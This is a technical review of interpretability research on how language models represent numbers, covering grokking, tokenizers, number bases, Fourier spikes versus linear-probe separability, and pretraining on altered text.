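Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to look for progress before the jump. They measured the loss with all other frequencies removed, and separately with only those five removed. Both measures changed steadily long before test accuracy did. They divide training into memorisation, formation of the rotation mechanism, and cleanup. During cleanup, weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, removes what the network had memorised. Test accuracy jumps during this phase, when the periodic features are already in place. They saw no grokking without this kind of regularisation. *Understanding AI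 from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describes a related explanation in which a memorising and a generalising solution compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

The short sums produced a similar jump in one of the AdamW runs. The network fitted all its training problems, and its test accuracy rose sharply between roughly 1.5 and 2 billion tokens. With the other seed, AdamW never fully fitted the training problems, and test accuracy stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues report that probe accuracy was near chance for the short sums in general. If this includes the network that grokked, then a network can learn to add pairs it has never seen without having embeddings from which a linear probe can read residues such as parity or the last digit.

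Weight decay may partly explain why the short-sum runs were so erratic. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, decay alone would halve the weights about every 700 steps. Fu and colleagues list AdamW settings for their models that decay weights much more slowly. If these settings also applied to the addition runs, decay would have shrunk the weights by less than 2% over the entire 3 billion tokens. With so little decay, a network may keep whatever solution it finds first. Four runs at one setting therefore can't establish that short sums never lead to stable periodic features, and a sweep over weight decay would be informative.

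The long sums did not produce grokking. Training and test accuracy rose together smoothly under both optimizers, and periodic features also rise smoothly when a model learns from text. The difference from the smaller set of 500,500 problems is probably due to memorisation. A network can memorise that set because each problem is repeated 1,000 times, but there are about 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers below a billion, so most long problems appear only once and memorising their answers helps little.

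The share of problems seen in training matters in modular addition too. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer Transformer to add mod 59, sometimes with letters standing for numbers. The model generalised to new pairs of numbers only if training covered about a quarter or more of the 3,481 possible pairs. The inputs to its MLP neurons matched the expected sums of cosine waves almost perfectly.

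### Changing only the tokenizer

Long and short sums differ in range and repetition as well as in carrying, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of tokens. Fu and colleagues therefore kept the task fixed at six-digit addition and trained networks with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, as Llama 3 does, and the other has single tokens for most numbers of up to six digits. Only the network with three-digit tokens developed the spikes and the separable residues for 2, 5 and 10.

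This rules out repetition as an explanation, because there are about 10¹² pairs of six-digit numbers and neither network could memorise them. But a tokenizer with six-digit tokens needs up to a million number embeddings instead of 1,000. At a width of 1,024, these would contain about a billion parameters, three times as many as the whole original network, and each embedding would be trained on about a thousandth as many examples. The network may have failed to learn residues partly because each number appeared so rarely in training.

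That objection doesn't apply to the short sums, where each of the 1,000 number tokens appeared well over a million times on average. Repetition could explain the failure with short sums, and rare numbers could explain the failure with six-digit tokens, but neither can explain both, while the lack of wrap-around can. The two cases don't match exactly, since some sums in the six-digit case reach a million and still need a second token, but together they make a better case than either alone.

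### Addition in bases 10, 15 and 16

If carrying produces the features, their periods should depend on the base in which numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to six digits in base 10, base 15 and base 16. Probes perfectly recovered the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 from the base-10 network, and those mod 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 network. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing.

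The success in base 15 is the clearer finding. Nothing about a Transformer favours the period 3, and small models trained on ordinary text have trouble with it, so its appearance here comes from the number system.

Fu and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure in base 16 based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies to moduli that are products of coprime factors, meaning factors with no common divisor above 1. Since 10 = 2 × 5, a number's residue mod 10 is equivalent to its residues mod 2 and mod 5, and a network can add the two separately. To find the last digit of 7 + 8, it can add odd and even to get odd, and add the residues 2 and 3 to get 0 mod 5. The last digit must then be 5, the only odd digit divisible by 5. In the same way, 15 splits into 3 and 5. But 16 can't be split this way, because any two of its factors above 1 share the divisor 2. If it is written as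 2 × 8, for example, 3 and 11 have the same residues mod 2 and mod 8, so those residues cannot distinguish them. Fu and colleagues conclude that a base-16 network has too little incentive to learn smaller residues such as parity.

The theorem shows which residues are enough to reconstruct a number, but not which ones a network can learn or use. In base 16, as in base 10, a number is even exactly when its last digit is even, and the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the operands. The last base-16 digit also determines a number's residues mod 4, 8 and 16, and each of these residues of a sum depends only on the same residue of the operands.

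Parity would be useful even to a base-16 network that scores answers with waves, although 16 has no coprime factorisation. Suppose the network uses one wave of period 16 to find the last digit. The right digit scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.92, a gap of 0.08. If the network adds a wave of period 2 with the same height, the right digit scores 2 and its neighbours fall below 0. The next-highest score is now 1.71, for the digits two steps away, so the gap grows to 0.29.

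Modular-addition networks provide stronger evidence against the explanation. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, which is prime and so can't be factorised, and their network still learned waves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with prime and composite moduli, including powers of 2 such as 64 and 256. They found waves in every case and judged that the modulus has little effect on what a network learns. The number of different frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

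They do see the network using a relative of the Chinese Remainder Theorem that needs no exact factors. A wave that completes 11 cycles in 66 numbers has period 6 and sorts the numbers cleanly by their residue mod 6. In 67 numbers, the same 11 cycles have a period of about 6.09. This blurs the groups, but the wave still rules out most wrong answers, and a few waves of different frequencies together leave only the right one. On this account, a network adding mod 16 can do as well as one adding mod 15.

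Applying the theorem to single digits raises another problem. If each token holds three digits, the sums wrap at 1,000 in base 10, 3,375 in base 15 and 4,096 in base 16. The coprime factors of 1,000 are 8 and 125, not 2 and 5, so one would expect waves of periods 8 and 125 based on the tokens' own modulus. The number of digits per token in bases 15 and 16 therefore matters, but Fu and colleagues do not specify it.

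The findings on modular addition show that peaks at arbitrary frequencies are normal for a network that adds by rotation, so the base-16 network may have learned periodic features that the probes for small residues could not detect. It is harder to explain why the networks in bases 10 and 15 learned harmonics of the base. The way Llama 3's tokenizer splits numbers could be the reason, as suggested above, but splitting base-16 numbers from the left should have favoured period 16 in the same way. If the base-16 network had such a tokenizer, its failure to learn that period counts against this conjecture too.

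Three bases, with one failure, are a small sample, especially since the short sums gave different results for different seeds. Bases 8 and 9, like 16, are powers of a prime, while 12 and 14 are products of coprime factors, so training in these four bases would show whether the factorisation matters.

A base with coprime factors doesn't guarantee the features either. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two networks trained on decimal multiplication. The first learned by implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes written intermediate steps from the training examples. In its last hidden layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Parity and the residue mod 5 together produce this arrangement. The second network, trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, showed no obvious pattern in the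 same layer.

### A narrower claim about pretraining

Zhou and colleagues concluded from GPT-2 that pretraining is crucial for adding with periodic features, but all their numbers were single tokens, so no answer wrapped around. The results of Fu and colleagues support the conclusion for this kind of addition. They used a different Transformer, a larger range of numbers and a second optimizer, and training still did not reliably produce features with periods 2, 5 and 10. The conclusion is wrong for addition training in general, because training on longer numbers produced these features in networks that had never been trained on language.

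Splitting numbers into tokens seems to matter because it introduces wrap-around into ordinary addition. The number of tokens is probably not decisive. Nanda and colleagues obtained periodic embeddings with single-token numbers because their task made the answers wrap. A direct test would be to train the short-sum network on all one million pairs, with every answer reduced mod 1000. If its embeddings became periodic, wrap-around would be sufficient without splitting. The result would also show whether wrapping at 1,000 is enough to favour periods of 2, 5 and 10, or whether the network learns others, as the one trained mod 113 did.

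## Different networks trained on the same text

Training on long sums gives a network periodic number embeddings without any text, but most language models learn theirs from text. Fu and colleagues tested how much these embeddings depend on network design. They trained four kinds of network on the same web pages, along with two older methods for making word vectors. All six produced Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Linear probes recovered the last digit well from three of the networks and with some success from the older word vectors. They recovered almost no information about it from the fourth network, an LSTM, although its spikes were more prominent than those of the other three.

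### Four networks and two older methods

Each of the four networks trained for one pass over about 9.4 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The text was split into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and training took about 18,000 weight updates. All four networks used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so every number from 0 to 999 had its own embedding. Each network tied its input and output embeddings and had an embedding table of 131 million parameters. The networks differed in how they used the embeddings to predict the next token.

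In a Transformer, attention gives each position direct access to all earlier positions. The other three are recurrent networks, which read the text token by token and keep a memory of fixed size. The LSTM (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, has gates that control how much of its memory to keep, overwrite and pass on. These gates depend on its own previous output through nonlinear functions. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recent linear recurrent networks. Their new memory is a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that depend on the current token, which makes them much faster to train on long texts than the LSTM. Mamba-2's memory fades at a rate that varies with the token. Gated DeltaNet's does too, but Gated DeltaNet can also correct a stored item instead of only adding to it.

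The two older methods give each word one fixed vector. Word2vec learns its vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) involves no network at all. It compares how often two tokens a and b occur close together with how often they would do so by chance:

PPMI(a, b) = max(0, log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))])

The values for one token and all its possible neighbours form that token's vector, usually after compression to fewer dimensions.

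### Probe scores by network and optimizer

Fu and colleagues trained the Transformer and the two linear recurrent networks once with Muon and once with AdamW, the optimizers from their addition experiments. They trained the LSTM with AdamW.

| Network | Parameters outside the embeddings | κ for the last digit, Muon | κ for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 189 million | 85.4% | 72.1% |
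| Gated DeltaNet | 186 million | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 185 million | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | 101 million | – | near 0% |

Word2vec reached 29.3% and PPMI 27.1%, so the probe got 34% to 36% of last digits right. The LSTM stayed near chance for every divisor tested, including 2, where the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet scored 96% and 95% with Muon.

These differences do not appear in the spectra. The Transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 have nearly identical spectra under both optimizers, and the LSTM has the same peaks, only larger. Fu and colleagues also found the peaks without a model, by representing each number only by how often it appears in the training text. The spectrum of these counts has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. Probes trained on the counts perform at chance.

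The effect of the optimizer is harder to interpret. As in the addition runs, Muon could influence the embeddings only through the rest of the network. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) describes Muon as updating each weight matrix along an orthogonalised version of the direction that reduces the error. Roughly, the step has the same size in every direction the gradient involves, so a few directions cannot dominate the update. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) links this to better learning of rare items. Most three-digit numbers are rare compared with ordinary words, so this could also help a network learn their last digits. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not fit Mamba-2, which scored slightly higher with AdamW.

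That reversal may not be real, because the difference for Mamba-2 is only 3.4 points, and with 1,000 numbers to classify, sampling error alone shifts a score of this size by about 1.4 points. The scores are averaged over several rounds of probing but apparently not over several pretraining runs, which would add further variation. Muon's 13-point advantage for the Transformer is too large to be sampling error in the probe, but it is a difference between two particular settings, since Fu and colleagues list one set of learning rates for each optimizer.

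### Scatter between and within classes

A probe succeeds if the class averages are far apart compared with the scatter of each class around its own average. Fu and colleagues describe both with two matrices from linear discriminant analysis, a method that Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Let μ be the average of all number embeddings and μ(r) the average for the numbers with residue r. Then

S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μ(r) − μ)(μ(r) − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T residues

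S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μ(r))(e(n) − μ(r))ᵀ, summed over all N numbers, with r the residue of n

S_B is the between-class scatter and S_W is the within-class scatter. For any unit vector v in the embedding space, vᵀS_B v is the variance of the class averages along v, and vᵀS_W v is the variance within the classes along v.

The spectrum determines the total of each over all directions. The between-class variance is Φ(T)/N, the identity given earlier, and the remaining frequencies supply the rest:

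within-class variance = (power at all other frequencies except 0) / N

A power spectrum contains no information about directions, and an invented example shows how much this matters. The example uses the numbers 0 to 999, a slow wave 100 · cos(2πn/1000), and a parity signal that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. One embedding has the slow wave in one coordinate and the parity signal in another. A second embedding has their sum in one coordinate and 0 in the other. Both have exactly the same power spectrum, with a sharp spike at period 2.

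A linear probe classifies parity without error when the signals are in separate coordinates, but when they share a coordinate, the best possible boundary is right for only about 53% of the numbers. The slow wave spreads the numbers over a range of 200 and the parity signal moves each by only 1, so even and odd numbers are mixed almost everywhere along the line.

The quantity that captures this difference is the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction:

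J = max over v of (vᵀS_B v) / (vᵀS_W v)

J is 1/5,000 in the shared coordinate. It has no upper limit in the embedding with separate coordinates, because the parity coordinate does not vary within a class. Fu and colleagues report that the trained LSTM has more harmonic power at period 10 than the trained Transformer, but that its J is two orders of magnitude smaller. The last digit affects the LSTM's embeddings mainly along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differ widely.

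Fu and colleagues trace this to the condition number of S_W, which is its largest eigenvalue λ_max divided by its smallest, λ_min. These eigenvalues are the within-class variances in the directions of most and least scatter. They prove that

Φ(T) / (N · (T − 1) · λ_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ(T) / (N · λ_min)

The upper limit is T − 1 times the condition number times the lower limit. For the LSTM the condition number is 8,569, so with T = 10 the limits differ by a factor of about 77,000. Harmonic power is therefore a very poor predictor of how well the classes separate.

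A high condition number allows a strong signal to disappear but does not guarantee it. The embedding with separate coordinates has the most uneven scatter possible, with all its within-class scatter in one direction, yet its parity is perfectly readable. The outcome depends on whether the class averages differ along directions of large or small scatter. The reported condition numbers also depend on how the embeddings were prepared. With 1,000 numbers in ten classes, S_W can have at most 990 nonzero eigenvalues, and the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so λ_min is zero until one projects them into a smaller space.

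Word frequency is a plausible source of the LSTM's scatter. In the paper introducing FoNE, a hand-built number code, Zhou and colleagues remarked that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect how often each number occurs in text. If an embedding contained only frequency, its period-10 signal would exist because round numbers are unusually common, but frequency also falls steeply from small numbers to large ones. A frequency threshold low enough to classify 500 as round would also classify 7 as round, because 7 is even more common. The signal and the scatter would therefore lie in the same direction, as in the shared coordinate above.

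Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's embeddings capture little beyond token frequency, because their spectrum closely resembles that of the raw token frequencies. But they also argue that very different embeddings can have similar spectra, so the resemblance is only weak evidence. One could test the suggestion directly by removing the part of each embedding that token frequency predicts and running the probe again.

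### Equal harmonic power with different separability

To prove that harmonic power of any size is compatible with near-chance probing, Fu and colleagues use an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

The term ⌊n/T⌋ is n divided by T, rounded down, which gives the number of complete blocks of T numbers before n. A sets the distance between neighbouring residues, and B the distance between neighbouring blocks.

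With T = 5, A = 1 and the 25 numbers from 0 to 24, the number 13 has residue 3 and two complete blocks before it, so e(13) = 3 + 2B. Every residue class contains one number from each of the five blocks, so B shifts all five class averages equally. The class averages therefore differ from the overall average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for any B. Their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, and the harmonic power is 25 · 2 = 50.

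| | B = 0.1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-class variance | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonic power Φ(5) | 50 | 50 |
| Within-class variance | 0.02 | 50 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | 36% |

With B = 0.1, the numbers with residue 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with residue 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on. Four boundaries in the gaps separate the five classes perfectly.

With B = 5, the residues along the line run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, five times over. A linear classifier for five classes can cut a line into at most five intervals and give each interval one label. Within an interval, any complete run of five neighbours contains one number from each class, so the label is right for one in five. Each of the four boundaries can add at most one further correct answer, where it cuts a run short. The best total is 5 + 4 = 9 out of 25, or 36%, and a suitable choice of boundaries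 reaches it. In general the limit is

accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)/N

For the last digits of 1,000 numbers this comes to 10.9%, barely above the 10% that guessing achieves.

When B = 5, e(n) = (n mod 5) + 5 · ⌊n/5⌋ = n, so the embedding is the ordinary number line. A straight line has some power at every frequency, so this embedding has harmonic power, but its spectrum falls smoothly from low to high frequencies with no spike at period 5.

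Other values of B change this only a little. The proof requires the blocks to stay apart, which they do only if B is larger than (T − 1) · A. The power at a harmonic is then less than (T/(T − 1))² times the level of the surrounding frequencies, or less than 1.23 times for T = 10. The theorem as stated concerns harmonic power and is correct. The slow wave with parity added is a better example of the further claim that a conspicuous spike can coexist with a failing probe, because the frequencies around its spike at period 2 have no power.

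The theorem limits how well the best possible classifier can do on a given set of points, but the LSTM's embeddings almost certainly have a perfect classifier, because they have more dimensions than there are numbers. The probe fails because the boundaries it learns from 900 numbers do not generalize to the other 100. J is still informative here as a measure of how strongly the regular pattern stands out from everything else the probe could fit.

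### Embeddings without harmonic power

The theorem has another half, which Fu and colleagues summarise by calling spikes necessary. If Φ(T) is zero, they state, no linear probe can classify the residues above chance. The ten-digit circle was a mild exception, and four numbers on a line give a stronger one:

e(0) = −1, e(1) = −0.1, e(2) = 1, e(3) = 0.1

The values for the even numbers average 0, as do those for the odd numbers, so there is no power at period 2. But a classifier that labels values below −0.5 as even and values above it as odd is correct for 0, 1 and 3 and wrong only for 2, an accuracy of 75%.

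Equal averages rule out a perfect score, because each class would need its own convex region and both regions would contain the shared average. But all but one of the points can still be classified correctly. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 999, 499 of the even numbers could be at −1, the remaining even number at 499 and all the odd numbers at 0. Both classes then average 0, and a boundary at −0.5 classifies 999 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

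The correct statement comes from *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure, which removes a chosen property from a model's vectors. The paper proves that when all class averages coincide, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant one. This holds for any convex loss, including that of logistic regression. In the example with four numbers, a probe that leans towards the boundary at −0.5 slightly lowers its loss on 0, 1 and 3 but raises it by at least as much on 2, which lies far on the wrong side.

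Loss and accuracy can also diverge in the other direction. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) describes a two-class classifier that is always right, but its confidence is so low that its loss is almost that of guessing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of private information in medical image embeddings, explains that when class averages are equal, some linear scores still carry information about how the classes rank, but a logistic probe fitted to its optimum on the same data gives every point the same score.

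The qualification "on the same data" matters for cross-validation because class averages that coincide over all the numbers may differ over the nine tenths that train the probe. If the average of a class's held-out numbers is above the overall average, the average of its remaining numbers must be below it. The probe then learns a difference that is the opposite of the one in the test numbers, so it can score below chance.

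This half of the theorem is of little practical use, because the harmonic power of a trained embedding is never exactly zero. It also doesn't show that a visible spike is necessary. Suppose that ten coordinates contain random noise with variance 1, and an eleventh is +0.03 for even numbers and −0.03 for odd ones. Over 1,000 numbers, the noise contributes a power of about 10 at every frequency, with large random variation, and the parity signal adds 0.9 at period 2. That is too little to produce a noticeable peak, but a boundary at 0 in the eleventh coordinate still separates even from odd numbers perfectly.

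### Residual connections in the LSTM

The LSTM differed from the other networks in several ways at once. Besides its recurrent mechanism, it had little more than half as many parameters outside the embeddings, it had no normalisation layers, and it was the only one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. It also lacked residual connections. In a stack with residual connections, each layer adds its output to its input, as the modules of GPT-2 do. In a plain stack, the output replaces the input:

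plain: h(ℓ) = LSTM(h(ℓ − 1))

residual: h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + LSTM(h(ℓ − 1))

Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM and retrained it. The condition number of the within-class scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Kappa rose from around zero to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. The parity score is close to that of the better networks, but the last-digit score is well below the Transformer's 72.1% with AdamW.

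This is the most informative experiment on the LSTM, because addition needs no extra parameters. The plain network therefore had enough capacity to make parity readable, and its recurrence did not prevent this. Fu and colleagues had already argued that capacity was not the problem, because an LSTM with 4 layers did as well as the one with 12. That argument is weak, since a smaller network can hardly show whether a larger one was too small. Limited capacity could still explain some of the remaining gap to the Transformer.

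The 4-layer LSTM is more useful as evidence about depth. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well with up to 4 layers, barely with 6 and very poorly with more than 8. The system used residual connections to improve the flow of gradients, the error signals that travel back through the layers during training. A plain stack of 12 layers is well into the range that caused trouble, so its embeddings may have received poor error signals. But a stack of 4 layers worked for translation, and the probe still scored at chance on the 4-layer LSTM. Depth alone is therefore not a sufficient explanation, unless web text is harder for such a network than translation.

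Alternatively, residual connections may help by giving the embeddings a direct route through the network. A token's embedding remains part of the running vector up to the last layer, where the model uses the same embedding table to score possible next tokens. In the plain LSTM, all information about a number must pass through every layer's gates. Adding residual connections to the 4-layer LSTM would help distinguish the two explanations, because a shallow network should gain little from better gradients.

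### Interpreting spectra without probes

On their project site, Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes "a weak diagnostic". A spike at period 10 shows that the average embedding depends on the last digit, but not whether the model can tell the last digit of a particular number. The frequencies of numbers in text are enough to produce such a spike. Finding the same spikes in two models is therefore weak evidence that both have learned the same thing about numbers. For example, the plain LSTM and the Transformer have the same peaks, but a linear probe works on only one of the two models.

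Fu and colleagues direct this criticism at both Nanda and colleagues and the GPT-2 study. But both studies also removed waves from their networks and saw performance collapse. Interventions like these test whether a network uses a wave, which neither a spectrum nor a probe can do. The criticism does apply to inferring from spikes in the embeddings of other pretrained models, such as RoBERTa, that these models represent residues in a usable form.

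Missing spikes should be interpreted with the same caution. As the example with ten noisy coordinates shows, parity could be perfectly readable from embeddings whose spectrum has no peaks, like those of the GPT-2-XL trained only on addition. In general, a probe scored on held-out numbers is a more direct test of number embeddings. Raw token frequency is a useful baseline because its spectrum has the spikes, but a probe trained on it fails.

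## Training on altered text

To find out what a network needs from text, Fu and colleagues trained the 300-million-parameter Transformer from the comparison of architectures on altered text. Every run used Muon and the same web pages, but each alteration removed a different kind of information about numbers. The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every alteration, but residue separability declined to varying degrees, with scores for the last digit ranging from slightly below the original to chance. Because the amount of text was held constant, these differences mainly reflect the kind of information in the text.

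### What each alteration removes

The Swap Numbers run replaces the number tokens in each 1,024-token sequence with a stretch of consecutive number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus, and leaves all the words in place. A sentence about a 47-year-old teacher may now describe a 300-year-old one. The numbers keep their natural order, such as 1, 2, 3 in a list, but are unrelated to the words around them. The pieces of long numbers also stay in order. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the year 2019 into 201 and 9, and after a swap the 9 is still the next number token after the 201, though the two may now be in different sentences.

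Unigram Replace also destroys the order by replacing every number token with one drawn independently at random, with the same probabilities as in the whole corpus. If 100 made up 2% of number tokens before, it still does, but the surrounding words and numbers no longer help predict where it occurs.

The remaining alterations restrict which tokens can influence each other, without changing the text itself. Isolate-k divides each sequence into segments with at most k number tokens, cutting halfway between numbers, and blocks attention across the cuts. With k = 1, no number token can affect the prediction of another, even indirectly through the words between them. The context-length runs cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, regardless of where the numbers are. With a window of 2, the network can learn only which token tends to follow which.

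| Training condition | κ for the last digit | Last digits the probe gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% | 58% |
| At most 1 number per segment | 45.0% | 51% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 75% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 53% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 47% |
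| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | near 0% | about 10% |

Each condition apparently had only one pretraining run, so differences of a few points, such as 45.0% versus 47.4%, may be due to chance. The larger differences are consistent, with κ rising each time the windows lengthen or more numbers can interact.

### Words and other numbers as sources of information

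Isolate-1 and Swap Numbers are nearly opposite experiments. Isolate-1 keeps the link between a number and its words but removes the influence of other numbers, and Swap Numbers does the reverse. Unigram Replace removes both. Together with the original run, they show what each source contributes:

| κ for the last digit | Other numbers are informative | Other numbers are not informative |
|---|---|---|
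| Words are informative | 85.4% | 45.0% |
| Words are not informative | 28.8% | near 0% |

The last digit is partly readable with either source alone, but neither score comes close to the original. The two scores add up to 73.8%, less than the network reaches with both sources. This difference may not mean much, because there is no reason to expect contributions to add up on the kappa scale.

Isolating the numbers also shortens the context, which by itself lowers κ, but a rough calculation suggests that this is not the main cause of the drop. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) found 1.74 million numbers in the 97 million words of the British National Corpus, or one in every 56 words. At that density, a segment with one number would average about 56 words, close to the length of the 64-token window. Yet κ is 45.0% with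 isolated numbers and 72.0% with the window, in which nearby numbers can still interact. The comparison is loose because web pages may contain more or fewer numbers than the corpus, and because numbers cluster in dates and tables, where the segments would be much shorter.

The amount of training also varies. Fu and colleagues compare the windows to a corpus of short documents, and a two-token document offers only one prediction. Windows of 2 would therefore give the network about half as many predictions to learn from, which may explain part of the low score. This cannot explain the lower score for Swap Numbers, which keeps all the predictions.

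Surprisingly, a window of two tokens is enough for κ = 40.6%. Some neighbours reveal a number's last digit. In English ordinals, "st" follows 21 and 31, "nd" follows 22 and "rd" follows 23. Words like "nearly" tend to come before round numbers, and the pieces of a long number are also neighbours. Fu and colleagues did not test which neighbours matter, but they could, for example by removing ordinals and retraining.

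When each segment contains only one number, the network retains parity better than the last digit. κ for parity is still 85.9%, compared with 96.1% for the original text. Most of what the network loses must therefore concern the residue mod 5, which together with parity determines the last digit.

The probes for other divisors suggest that what the network learns from text is tied to decimal notation. On the original text, residues mod 3, 7 and 9 stay near chance. Fu and colleagues describe the score for T = 4, κ = 34.9%, as nontrivial, but parity explains almost all of it. A probe that detects only parity can narrow a number's residue mod 4 to two options and pick one at random. At the network's parity accuracy of about 98%, this would give κ = 32%. The remaining three points are within sampling error for 1,000 numbers.

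### Why number frequencies produce spikes

The network trained on redrawn numbers could learn nothing about a particular number except how often it occurs, so the network's spikes must come from how often numbers occur.

People write round numbers far more often than their neighbours. In the British National Corpus, 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. Woodin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the counts of all numbers from 1 to a million. Multiples of 10 were about 12 times as frequent as expected for their size, and especially round numbers such as 50 or 200 were more frequent still. Being a multiple of 5 made almost no difference on its own. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) found that frequency depends on magnitude and roundness in Dutch, English, German and French texts.

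Suppose that the frequency of a number depended only on its last digit, as in this invented table:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of each number | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

These counts, listed for the numbers 0 to 999, form a signal that repeats every ten numbers. The size of its period-2 wave is the total count for the even digits minus the total for the odd digits, or 22 − 12 = 10. Weighting the ten counts by cosines of other periods gives 5 for period 10, 9 for period 5, 5 for period 3.33 and 9 for period 2.5. All other frequencies except the constant average cancel over the full range, so the rest of the spectrum consists only of spikes at the harmonics of period 10.

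A preference for multiples of 10 would be enough to produce the peaks at periods 2 and 5. If numbers ending in 0 occurred ten times and all others twice, each of the five sums would be 8. The peaks thus don't require people to favour even numbers or multiples of 5 as such. Woodin and colleagues found little preference for multiples of 5 as such and did not test for a preference for even numbers. Either preference would change the heights of the peaks. In the table, the extra occurrences of even numbers raise the peak at period 2, and those of numbers ending in 5 raise the peaks at periods 5 and 2.5 and lower the rest.

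In real text, larger numbers also appear less often. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, found a heavy-tailed distribution made up of several power laws. This decline adds low-frequency power to the Fourier spectrum of the counts, but the effect of round numbers is still clearly visible.

Frequencies have to enter the embeddings because the network uses them to predict. Suppose that a number comes next in the redrawn text. Nothing indicates which one, so the best estimate for n is its share of all number tokens, p(n). Since the probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit, which is h · e(n) for a last-layer output h, a well-trained network must satisfy

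h · e(n) − h · e(m) = log p(n) − log p(m)

for any two numbers n and m. With the frequencies of the British National Corpus, the logit of 100 would have to exceed that of 99 by log(14,819/881), or about 2.8. Along the direction of h, the embeddings therefore reproduce the logarithms of the frequencies, including the jump at every round number. A network can hardly predict this text well without acquiring spikes. But this one direction contains no more information about residues than the raw counts, on which a linear probe also fails.

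Frequency may affect the length of the vectors too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), a study of models that turn whole texts into vectors, reports that frequent tokens tend to have shorter embeddings than rare ones. The study used length as a stand-in for frequency and found that the models did not handle frequent numbers clearly or consistently better than rare ones. It therefore suggests that adding more numbers to pretraining text may do little for numeracy. This fits the result for redrawn numbers, where the network was trained on as many number tokens as the original one but learned no readable residues.

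### Circles from co-occurrence statistics

Frequency explains the spikes but not the separable residues, which disappear when numbers no longer have characteristic neighbours. A theory of how neighbours can produce periodic geometry comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. It concerns months, historical years and places, and it starts from word vectors such as those of word2vec. These vectors depend on a table M that compares co-occurrence with chance, as PPMI does, but keeps the negative values:

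M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

The coordinates of the word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table only multiplies by a constant called the eigenvalue. Patterns with larger eigenvalues take up more of the embedding.

Karkada and colleagues assume that M depends only on the distance in time or space between the things two words name. January and March would then co-occur, relative to their frequencies, as strongly as June and August. They call this translation symmetry and show that it describes real text well. In a table of months with this property, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of every such table are waves.

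An example with four seasons shows why. The table M has 3 for a season with itself, 1 for adjacent seasons and 0 for opposite ones. One pattern is 1 for winter, −1 for summer and 0 for spring and autumn. Multiplying it by M gives 3 for winter and −3 for summer. Spring and autumn stay at 0 because each is equally close to winter and summer, whose contributions cancel. The result is three times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 3. The same holds for the pattern that is 1 for spring, −1 for autumn and 0 for the other two. With these two patterns as coordinates, the seasons lie on a circle in their natural order. A faster wave, which alternates between 1 and −1 from season to season, has an eigenvalue of 1 and contributes less.

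For months and years, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Karkada and colleagues derive the size of each wave from this:

a(k) = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is the frequency of the wave and σ sets how far the association between words reaches. The size declines as k grows, so slow waves dominate, and plots of the strongest components show a circle for months and an open curve for years. These predictions matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia as well as the internal representations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word vectors.

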